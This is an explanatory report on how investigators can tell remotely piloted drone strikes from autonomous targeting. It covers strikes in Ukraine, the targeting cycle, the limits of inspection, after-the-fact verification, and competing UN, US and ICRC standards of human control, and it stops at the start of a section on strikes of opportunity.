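# Verifying human control of drone strikes: telling remote piloting from autonomous targeting

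## Remotely piloted and autonomous drones, and why inspection before use cannot tell them apart

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon. It is remotely piloted if a person flies it and fires its weapon over a communication link. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention in those tasks. The same aircraft can work either way, because the difference is mostly in the software. Around 40 countries have armed drones, according to the physicist Jürgen Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024). Since 2014, governments have been discussing how to regulate weapons that attack without a person's decision, in talks under a UN weapons convention. Such a rule is of little use unless someone can establish whether a person or the software chose the target of a given strike.

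### Two strikes in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told The New York Times that operators had sent the drone towards the station, but that its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, picked the final target over the last stretch of the flight (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026). The drone failed to steer around a building and exploded before reaching the target. The experts based their account on the wreckage of this and similar drones, which contained a small commercial computer but no antenna for receiving an operator's commands. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the same reporting, describes the drone as "guided entirely" by artificial intelligence, which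 is a little strong, because a person had picked the filling station.

Further down the Dnipro, in Kherson Province, human operators chose the targets. From July 2024, Russian drone operators across the river struck ambulances and civilians on foot and in vehicles, according to the UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025). RFE/RL's *Russian Drone Attacks In Ukraine's Kherson Amount To War Crimes, Says UN* reports the Commission's finding that the operators followed their victims on live video.

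Remotely piloted and autonomous drone attacks look much alike from the street. A bystander sees a small uncrewed aircraft approach and then an explosion, but cannot see whether anyone is watching through the camera.

Whether a person or software chose the target matters greatly to a war-crimes investigator. The Commission concluded that the Kherson attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity, and that their primary purpose was to spread terror. A finding about purpose requires a person who had that purpose, and an operator who has followed a pedestrian on a screen knows what he is about to hit. In Zaporizhzhia, if the Ukrainian account is right, nobody watched the final choice, so investigators would have to look at the people who trained the program, picked the station and launched the drone. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes the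 underlying worry as an "accountability gap", in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and nobody answers for it because no human chose that target.

On 21 November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum for these talks, failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among those opposed. A group of government experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Altmann describes an old problem of arms control that any such instrument will face. A state that complies must fear that a partner is secretly violating the agreement, and that fear gives even honest states a motive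 to cheat.

The state that operates the drone may also want a way to verify human control, because its adversaries can accuse it of letting machines kill, and without evidence it can only deny the charge. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, list the ability to refute false allegations among the benefits that would persuade states to accept monitoring.

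### How a remotely piloted drone works

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large American drone with a wingspan of 20 metres. According to the US Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, a full system consists of the aircraft with its sensors and weapons, a ground control station, a satellite link, and the crews. The aircraft carries infrared and daylight cameras, a radar that makes images of the ground, and a laser that measures distance and marks targets. It can carry up to eight Hellfire missiles, which home in on the spot the laser marks. A pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, while a sensor operator runs the cameras and guides the weapons.

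The aircraft sends video and other sensor data to the station, where the crew looks at them, decides what to do and sends commands back. For take-off and landing, the signal goes directly between the aircraft and an antenna within its line of sight. Beyond the horizon, it goes by satellite. This allows what the Air Force calls remote split operations, in which one crew near the runway launches and recovers the aircraft while another, in the continental United States, flies the rest of the mission. The people who launched a Reaper may therefore have had no part in the attack it carried out.

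The short-range drones over Kherson work on the same principle but use far cheaper parts. The pilot of a first-person-view drone sees live video from its onboard camera, and JURIST's *UN commission finds Russia targets Ukraine civilians using short-range drones* (2025) notes that this video lets operators identify and select specific targets.

Remotely piloted drones have always automated some of the flying. An autopilot keeps the aircraft stable, and many drones follow a programmed route. The Reaper can now also take off and land by itself, though a human crew must still monitor the safety of the flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. The existing aircraft gained this ability through "software enhancements", as Rosado calls them in *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*, which let the pilot activate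 and monitor a pre-planned mission profile. Automated landing is uncontroversial, but it shows how ordinary it is for new code to change what an aircraft can do without a crew flying it by hand.

Specialists describe the human role in a strike by its relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A person is in the loop if they select and engage the target, and on the loop if they supervise, and can override, a system that does its own targeting. If nobody does either, the human is out of the loop. Gubrud and Altmann would accept only a person in the loop, with a narrow exception for defences against incoming missiles and shells, for which they would accept supervision because human reactions are too slow.

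These terms describe a particular use of a drone, not the aircraft itself, so a single flight may need two of them. According to the Ukrainian account of Zaporizhzhia, a person was in the loop for the filling station but not for the tank.

### The targeting cycle and its critical functions

Choosing a target involves a series of tasks, and a person may do some of them while software does the rest. The US Department of Defense's manual on joint targeting (2018) divides the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The table lists these steps alongside the three critical functions that definitions of autonomous weapons are based on, which are identifying, selecting and engaging a target.

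| Step | What happens | What comes out of it | Critical function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors pick up something that may be a target | A possible target that deserves a closer look | |
| Fix | Sensors focus on it to confirm what it is and exactly where | Positive identification, a precise location, an estimate of the time available | Identifying |
| Track | Sensors keep it in view and follow its movements | Continuous contact; after a loss of contact, a likely return to "fix" or even "find" | |
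| Target | Staff check it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon | A decision to engage | Selecting |
| Engage | The order goes out to the people who will strike, and they carry it out | The use of force | Engaging |
| Assess | Observers confirm the impact and make a first estimate of the damage | An initial report, sometimes a second attack | |

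The fit is rough because identification begins in the first step and continues until the weapon strikes. The manual requires the force to keep checking, before and during the engagement, for changes that might affect the decision. The steps can also overlap or repeat. If one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, as a Reaper does, "find" and "fix" can happen almost at once, and approval can follow after much shorter coordination. Two people may have completed all six steps in a few minutes, so an investigator should not expect to find six separate decisions made at six desks.

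A person may also choose the target early. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, separates deliberate targeting, where there is time to put a target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, where a target turns up too late for that. With a planned target, the six steps mainly confirm a choice somebody has already made, perhaps well before take-off. So the absence of a human decision in the last minute does not by itself show that software selected the target. A person may have selected that object beforehand, or (as in Zaporizhzhia) only the place where the software was to search for a target.

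### Three duties under the law of war

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every weapon, however automated. Three of its duties come up often in judging a drone strike. Distinction requires the attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target again, choosing a different weapon, or calling off the strike.

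Distinction depends heavily on identification in the "fix" step. Proportionality depends mainly on the "target" step, where staff estimate the harm to civilians and somebody approves the strike. The Department of Defense's manual rules out making that decision solely by a "mechanistic or numeric process" when an attack may kill or injure civilians. Precautions apply throughout the sequence, until impact.

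Horowitz and Scharre stress that these duties bind human beings. A machine can neither obey nor break the law of war, and a person who commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon is responsible for it. The Zaporizhzhia program's recognition of a propane tank identified only a kind of object. It did not settle the questions the three duties raise, such as whether the tank served any military purpose and how many people were standing near it. Those questions remained unsettled unless a person had answered them before launch.

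### What an inspector can and cannot see

If a treaty banned all armed drones, inspectors could verify it largely by looking at the aircraft. Altmann lists the signs: bomb bays, machine guns, and hard points, the fittings under the wings or fuselage that hold weapons. The now defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Vienna Document, under which states inspect one another's forces and observe their manoeuvres, offer a model. Altmann would prefer such a ban but thinks it is too late for one, because so many countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon. That leaves a rule that permits remote piloting and forbids autonomous attack, but nothing on the outside of a drone shows whether it can attack autonomously.

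Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical evidence that a drone's targeting software does not provide. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not another, the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the two as identical from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors also confirm the number of re-entry vehicles on a missile (the parts that carry its warheads back through the atmosphere), according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a forbidden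 one. An armed drone presents the same difficulty because its targeting program emits nothing that an inspector could measure.

A drone's hardware offers some evidence of how it is controlled, but a missing component is usually more informative than one that is present. If an aircraft has neither a cockpit nor a link to an operator, an inspector may reasonably infer that its owners mean it to act autonomously. But a link doesn't rule out autonomy, as Gubrud (2014) observes in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, because a drone with a good link may also be able to attack without it. Similarly, Kallenborn would treat the absence of chips designed for AI as strong evidence against autonomy, but their presence as weak evidence for it, since a remotely piloted drone may use them to process video or to steer the last part of its flight towards a target that a person has picked. Inspection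 can therefore classify drones that lack a link or a capable computer, but not those that have both, which are likely to become more common.

Whether such a drone is remotely piloted or autonomous depends on its code, and a single aircraft may hold code for both modes. Kallenborn suggests that lethal autonomy might be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely. Gubrud and Altmann had made the argument twelve years earlier. If a drone can already find, track and rank targets and then waits for a person to say "go", its owners may need only a software switch to remove the person. If it lacks those abilities but has good sensors and a general-purpose computer, they may need only to install a new program.

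Altmann expects armed forces to reject software inspections as far too intrusive. This seems very likely, since an adversary could learn from the code how the weapon recognises its targets, and so how to fool it. Access to the code would not settle whether a drone was remotely piloted or autonomous anyway. Gubrud notes that even well-documented software is difficult to interpret, and that a state with something to hide could obscure or encrypt it. Neural networks, which learn from examples, add a further difficulty. Researchers are developing methods to explain how these networks work, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods do not yet yield evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

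Even an inspector who overcame all these obstacles would learn only what was on the computer that day. Altmann points out that the owners could quickly upload a modified version that included autonomous attack after the inspection. This seems the hardest obstacle to overcome. Better tools might one day make code easier to read, and a generous treaty might give inspectors access to it, but even after a clean result they could not be certain which program was on board during a later strike.

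Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that a state would struggle to hide the extensive development and testing that militarily potent autonomous weapons would need. That may still be true of large systems, but the argument now looks weaker for cheap drones. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage costs a few hundred dollars, and Kallenborn remarks that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Ukraine did notice the Russian tests, which it says began in May 2026, but it noticed them because they took place over its own city.

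### From inspection to checking after the strike

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, concluded that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann quotes this judgement along with the commission's advice to look for technical means of verifying future agreements. The judgement was sound for inspection before use, but as a claim about verification in general it did not account for a proposal made eight years earlier.

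Gubrud and Altmann accepted in 2013 that nobody could verify that software lacked an autonomous option. They proposed instead to check after an attack whether a human had directly controlled it, an approach called ex post verification. States would keep records of each engagement, sealed against later alteration, and would show particular records to a treaty body when there was good reason to suspect a violation. A year later, Gubrud wrote that it may be impractical to verify a ban on autonomous weapons as such, but possible to verify a requirement of human control in each use of force.

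Human control is easier to verify after a strike than before use, because the investigator needs evidence of only one event, that an identifiable person selected the target and ordered the attack. An inspector who visits beforehand has to prove that the software could never select and attack a target on its own.

Kallenborn reached a similar position in 2025 by a different argument. Arms control has traditionally focused on production and acquisition, he argues, which makes sense for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons because they all need special materials, equipment and skills. Autonomy needs few of these, so he would focus instead on what a weapon is doing, or has done, in combat. His approach relies less on the operating state's goodwill than Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, which depends on records that the state keeps and hands over. His evidence comes mostly from captured drones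 and how they behaved in the air.

Both versions check a strike only afterward, which is too late for the people it killed, and a state can still keep an autonomous mode ready on drones that it has so far flown by hand. Gubrud and Altmann saw a significant risk of such secret preparation, so they wanted inspections and national intelligence to continue alongside the records. Kallenborn does not expect his approach to deter every use of autonomous weapons, but he hopes it would deter the worst ones.

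## Choosing the standard of human control to verify

Before investigating whether a person controlled a strike, an investigator must decide what counts as control, because two investigators who agree on every fact can reach opposite findings if they apply different standards. In Zaporizhzhia, according to the Ukrainian account, a person chose a filling station and the software chose a tank. That meets a standard that only requires a person to choose the place to attack, but not one that requires a person to choose the object the weapon hits.

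No treaty specifies which standard to use. The closest to an agreed text is the final report of the UN group of governmental experts, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The UN's disarmament office lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The United States has its own definitions, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants tighter limits. In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed a stricter rule than any of these.

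Some of these texts define a type of weapon, while others set out what people must do when they use one. An investigator needs both, because a drone that can choose its own targets may still have hit one that its pilot chose.

### The UN group's characterisation

Under paragraph 25 of the 2026 report, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The system "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The international lawyer Aurel Sari examines this wording phrase by phrase in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

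Before the group adopted the paragraph, its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated the agreed reading for the record. His remarks appear in a United Nations transcript that was produced by speech-recognition software and is not an official record. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and that the designers' intended purpose doesn't matter. A drone with a working autonomous mode therefore fits the characterisation even when a pilot is flying it by hand, so showing that a drone fits does not prove that it selected its own target in a particular strike.

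The reference to loss of life also describes a capability. It was not in the main sentence of the 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*. On the Chair's reading, a system that can kill still fits the characterisation even if a particular strike destroyed only an empty truck.

The clause about who sets the target matters most for checking a single strike. Under the December draft, a system still counts as autonomous if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. The 2026 version keeps that idea and adds an exclusion. A system stays within the characterisation if people define only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It falls outside only if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets". The Chair's example was a particular formation that they had identified.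 An officer who designates three armoured vehicles parked at a crossroads has determined a specific group. An officer who sends a drone to look for armoured vehicles in a valley has named only a category, and the software determines which vehicles to attack.

Bangladesh wanted the text to read "a group of specific targets" instead. It feared that a "specific group" would let the system pick out individuals within a broader category, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 31 August. The Chair's explanation only partly removes this worry. Suppose an officer designates a column of ten trucks and the software picks the fourth. On the Chair's reading, a person seems to have determined the target, although nobody chose that truck.

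Ireland also argued in the same debate that an operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the larger the area it covers. It therefore supported a Brazilian proposal to tie the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. According to a United Nations transcript, another delegation replied that the essential question is who determines the target, and that the precise moment is secondary. The interpretation that the Chair recorded on the last day sets no limit on how long before the attack the human choice may be made. Ireland's point still holds when that choice is used as evidence, because a choice made ten hours before impact shows much less about what the person knew than one made ten minutes before.

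The group also argued over the verb "identify", which it dropped in May 2025 and restored that December, as Sari recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The verb was among the most debated issues of the September session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Because "and" joins the three verbs, a state might claim that the text doesn't cover its weapon if a human makes even a token contribution to identification. For example, an operator could confirm that a shape on the screen is a vehicle and leave the software to decide which vehicle to hit. Sari would prefer to close this loophole by going back to "select and engage" and treating identification as a part of selection.

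Another question is which components count as part of the weapon system. The December draft required a "functionally integrated combination", which suggested that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to work. The Chair maintained that "operating together" conveys the same meaning. Sari doubts this because of how networks of sensors and weapons operate. One aircraft may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and another aircraft may strike, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. If he is right, an investigator who examines only the drone that exploded may be looking at the wrong part of the system.

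### The American definitions

The US Department of Defense sets its policy in Directive 3000.09. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026), a working paper completed in August, still cites the version of 25 January 2023. Under that version, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if a person supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

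The directive covers both kinds. Its scope includes guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", according to the annotated text published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023).

In practice the American standard is similar to the UN one, since both depend on whether a person selected the specific target or group. But the American definition does not include the word "identify", so an operator's help with identification would not make a weapon semi-autonomous. The semi-autonomous category also depends on intention, so a missile whose seeker locks on to the wrong vehicle is still semi-autonomous, and the strike is an error rather than an autonomous attack.

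The directive's best-known requirement is that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody can test a strike against that requirement until someone has specified what level was appropriate. The directive is also US policy for its own forces, so an investigator can hold the United States to it but not Russia.

### Two stricter standards

The ICRC, which has a recognised role in promoting the law of war, defines autonomous weapons much as the UN group does, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The two differ mainly in what the ICRC would forbid. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence or approach can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which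 such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack objects only if they are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become military objectives through their location, purpose or use, and can lose that status. The working paper describes a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while. A weapon programmed to hit that bus might reach it after it had gone back to carrying civilians. Earlier drafts contained the restriction to objectives by nature, and the ICRC complained in August 2026 that it had disappeared.

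Gubrud and Altmann's 2013 rule is stricter about the decision itself, because it requires the commander to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment. The difference from the UN text is clearest with targeting support software, which proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that the group's draft characterisation would not cover such software, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. If software names a building as a target and an officer approves it on that basis, a person has selected the target under the UN and American definitions, but the approval fails Gubrud and Altmann's rule because the officer relied on the machine's assessment.

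Taken literally, their rule might prohibit almost every modern strike, because a radar image is also produced by a machine. It makes more sense if "assessment" means a conclusion about what the target is or whether to attack it. A commander may then use the image but must draw the conclusion personally. Even then, this is the hardest of the standards to verify, because an investigator would have to know what the commander looked at as well as which button somebody pressed.

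### Whether people can exercise control before launch

The December 2025 draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that delegations had disputed for years. In 2025 the Chair asked them three questions, reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Does the law of war always require direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target? Can people sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target? Which features of the situation should determine how much control is necessary, and when?

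By the final week of talks, few delegations argued that the law requires continuous manual control. According to a United Nations transcript, the ICRC agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. The law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, meaning they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Canada accepted direct or indirect control, before or during an attack. Israel listed system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate as ways of exercising human judgement without continuous supervision.

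Singapore argued for control in advance on practical grounds. One proposed edit would have required people to remain able to put their judgement into effect "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore answered that an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. It added that constant human control seems to contradict the notion of autonomy. The argument is convincing for missile defence, for which Gubrud and Altmann themselves made an exception, but much less so for a drone that circles over a town for an hour.

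Other delegations feared that indirect control would become a formality. Bangladesh wanted people to determine the specific targets, and warned that the words "directly or indirectly" must not make their involvement "merely remote or procedural". Panama raised the accountability gap. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, likewise tied meaningful accountability to meaningful human control in its *Statement on Box V* (2026).

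The central legal duty is to verify a target before attacking it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari's Lieber Institute article divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack on that kind of object, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one in question. People can complete all four before launch if a person selects the target, but they cannot complete the last if the weapon selects it. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, can fly into an area where nobody knows the position of any radar, search for emissions and dive on a signal that matches its stored library. People decided beforehand that hostile radars were lawful targets, but only the weapon confirms that a particular emitter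 is a hostile radar.

The ICRC holds that people may not delegate such legal determinations to machines. It therefore treats the attack as beginning when the weapon is activated. At that point, the users must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it operates, would be lawful. Sari objects that there is nothing yet to classify at activation, and that the ICRC itself wants attackers to keep gathering information during an attack. He concludes that a machine may carry out part of the verification if its operator can predict its performance and account for it afterwards.

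Sari is right that nobody can confirm an object before the weapon has found it. But this supports the ICRC's limits at least as well as it supports his conclusion, because the fewer civilian objects a weapon could mistake for its target, the less the final confirmation matters. The disagreement also affects where an investigator should look, since the ICRC's view makes evidence from before activation decisive, while Sari's also includes the data the weapon used to match the object to its target profile.

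The group eventually changed the phrase "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", which the 2026 text requires. Israel preferred the new order because, it said, the old phrase could be read as a single concept that suggests ongoing human control over the system. The United Kingdom also supported the change, while Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new. An investigator who cites the 2026 text should therefore not treat the absence of a live operator as a failure in itself.

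Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the references to control and human judgement as creating no new legal standard, and as not "requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. That was one state's interpretation, though it is hard to find a delegation in these debates that explicitly demanded constant direct control.

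### The measures, and how context changes them

The December 2025 draft is more useful to an investigator where it lists what states should do to ensure control:

- They should operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
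- They should make sure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
- They should confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the group had already listed such limits in 2023, covering targets, duration and geographical scope. During the final week, the Chair's proposal no longer mentioned the number of engagements, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked him to put it back. In the revised draft of 3 September, he chose "material" to describe the kind of change that matters because he found words such as "substantially" too ambiguous, according to a United Nations transcript.

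Sari points out that requiring human assessment of legal obligations could mean either that a human must be answerable for the assessment or that a human must carry it out. Naming a responsible person in the chain of command would satisfy the first meaning. The second requires evidence that someone considered whether the attack was lawful. Sari thinks only the first is tenable, because the second would make every autonomous weapon illegal. An investigator should state which meaning a finding relies on.

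Delegations also disagreed about whether a state must take all of these measures. The ICRC called them a minimum for every autonomous weapon, with only the details varying by case. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. If a state did not limit flight time, the ICRC would call that a failure of control, while Canada would first want to know what other measures were in place. Neither view includes numerical limits, and the ICRC acknowledged that the text does not set a maximum area or flight time. An investigator can therefore use records to establish that a limit existed and that the drone stayed within it, but has to argue separately that the limit was too loose.

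That argument depends on context, and the debates suggest which factors matter. One is the time available, as Singapore's air-defence example shows. If a crew had twenty minutes of clear video and a working link, the speed of war hardly excuses the absence of a human decision. The time and distance since a person last assessed the target also matter, for the reason Ireland gave. More control is appropriate where civilians may be present, or where the target is military only because of its current use, like the ICRC's bus. A system whose behaviour is hard to predict in a given setting needs tighter limits than one tested in similar conditions. The December draft calls for tests that include realistic simulations, and the ICRC wanted the group to keep the later draft's requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

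States can also use context as an excuse. Canada would let human judgement determine how much control a situation requires, and a state accused of a bad strike will tend to claim that the circumstances required very little. Reasons recorded before launch therefore deserve more weight than reasons a ministry gives afterwards.

### Where the talks stand

The September report recommended that the November Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The Chair presented these recommendations to a preparatory meeting a week after the report's adoption, according to the meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria found the outcome well below its expectations and regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Among other things, the changes removed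 a paragraph restricting the manufacture, acquisition and transfer of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, the number of supporters had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted to let each state decide the forms of control. Türkiye rejected the idea that the group's work should lead to a binding treaty.

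Most states favoured a binding agreement before the Review Conference, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. They secured only a mandate to draft an instrument whose legal status remains open. For now, a finding that software selected a target does not by itself establish a violation of international law. The investigator must still show a breach of distinction, proportionality or precautions, or of another rule the state has accepted.

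The UN texts are of little help with verification. The December 2025 draft would require states to have "effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that may involve violations. It would not establish international inspections or a treaty body, or require states to show records to anyone abroad. The Chair's summary of the adopted elements mentions responsibility and accountability but not international verification. On 3 September, the Chair had reduced one of the last paragraphs of the draft to its essentials so that it would not interfere in "internal matters". Judging by its position and his description, this was probably the clause on national investigations. Türkiye added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. The sealed records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed would therefore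 need a new provision in the 2027–2028 draft, or an arrangement outside it.

### Statements that a record can confirm or refute

The claim "the pilot selected this vehicle two minutes before impact" can be checked, because a recording could show it to be false. The table turns each standard into claims of this kind, since no one can check a claim such as "humans retained appropriate control." The measures, including the limit on the number of engagements, come from the December 2025 draft. A strike can satisfy some rows and fail others, so a finding should list the rows it relies on.

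| Standard | Statement to check | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN characterisation, 2026 | The people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determined this target or the specific group it belonged to | A person designated this object or formation before the engagement | People entered only a category or an area, and the software determined the object |
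| US Directive 3000.09 | An operator selected this target or target group | An operator's selection, then an attack on the same target | The weapon selected the target after activation, even if a supervisor could have overridden it |
| ICRC: type of target | The weapon's target profile covered only military objectives by nature, and no people | A target profile limited to objects such as tanks or military radars | A profile that included people, or objects that are military only through their use |
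| ICRC: assessment before activation | The users assessed every strike the weapon might make | An assessment from before activation that covers the whole area, the whole period and all possible targets | The users activated the weapon without one, or it covered only part of the area or period |
| Measure: chain of command | A named commander was responsible, and a human assessed the legal obligations | An order with a name and a time, and that person's legal assessment | No one had authority over the mission, or nobody made the assessment |
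| Measure: limits on the operation | The weapon stayed within set limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Limits from before launch that match the flight and the strike | No limits existed, or the weapon exceeded one |
| Measure: no self-modification | The mission parameters at impact were those a person had approved | Identical parameters at launch and impact, or a person's approval of each change | The system made a material change on its own |
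| Measure: deactivation | Someone could have stopped the weapon in time, or it could have neutralised itself | A working stop command or self-neutralisation mechanism during the flight | The link was down and the weapon had no such mechanism |
| Gubrud and Altmann, 2013 | The commander judged the target without relying on a machine's assessment | The commander examined the images or other information and reached a conclusion from them | The commander approved the target solely on the strength of a software label, score or recommendation |

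## Tracing who decided what across the targeting cycle

To check a claim that "an operator selected this target" or "the commander judged the target", an investigator first has to identify the operator or commander. That person is often not the one who fired. In American and NATO practice, analysts, lawyers, commanders and aircrew divide the work of choosing a target, and the person who releases the weapon may know less about the target than any of the others.

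In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof (2018) describes this division of labour in detail. She attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke to more than fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, legal advisers and commanders. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned her research, which describes how Western forces work when they follow their own procedures. The chain of people behind a first-person-view drone in Kherson may be much shorter.

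### A planned strike

The American targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the targeting process into six phases. The six steps from "find" to "assess", including the strike itself, all belong to the fifth phase. NATO's process is much the same, and Ekelhof explains who acts in each phase.

In the first phase, the North Atlantic Council, where the member states' representatives sit, approves broad sets of targets such as air defences or supply depots, and the joint force commander turns its guidance into military tasks. In the second phase, intelligence analysts study how an enemy system works and where it is vulnerable. This can take months and ideally begins in peacetime, so somebody may have picked out a target before the war started. Staff then vet the target by checking that the intelligence is correct and that the object has the function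 recorded in the file. They also validate it by checking whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. A working group reviews the file several times before it goes to a board of legal and other advisers, national representatives and the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends the target.

In the third phase, specialists recommend a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. In the fourth, the commander gives final approval and assigns the target to a part of the force, such as its air component. A unit's own planners and aircrew take over only after that. One intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Ekelhof doesn't vouch for the figure, but if it is roughly right, the crew may have little left to decide.

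An investigator also needs to know whose rules applied. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), which replaced the edition Ekelhof used, leaves vetting to the member states. The United States requires, in a reservation to the doctrine, that its own intelligence, operations and legal staff review each target. Two aircraft in the same coalition may therefore attack targets that have gone through different checks.

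In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post that gives her own views and not the organisation's, Ekelhof describes a strike on a planned target. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of harm to civilians, the recommended weapons, the intended point of impact and the weather forecast. The bombs steer themselves to the coordinates by satellite navigation, so the pilot doesn't need to see the compound and, in this weather, probably can't. Once the pilot is in range, the bomb's computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses the switch. If the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask for permission. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or considers whether the attack is lawful.

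The pilot in this example was on board, but the example applies equally to remote crews. If a remote crew had dropped the same bomb, an investigator who interviewed only the crew would have learned almost nothing about why the compound was attacked.

### A strike of opportunity

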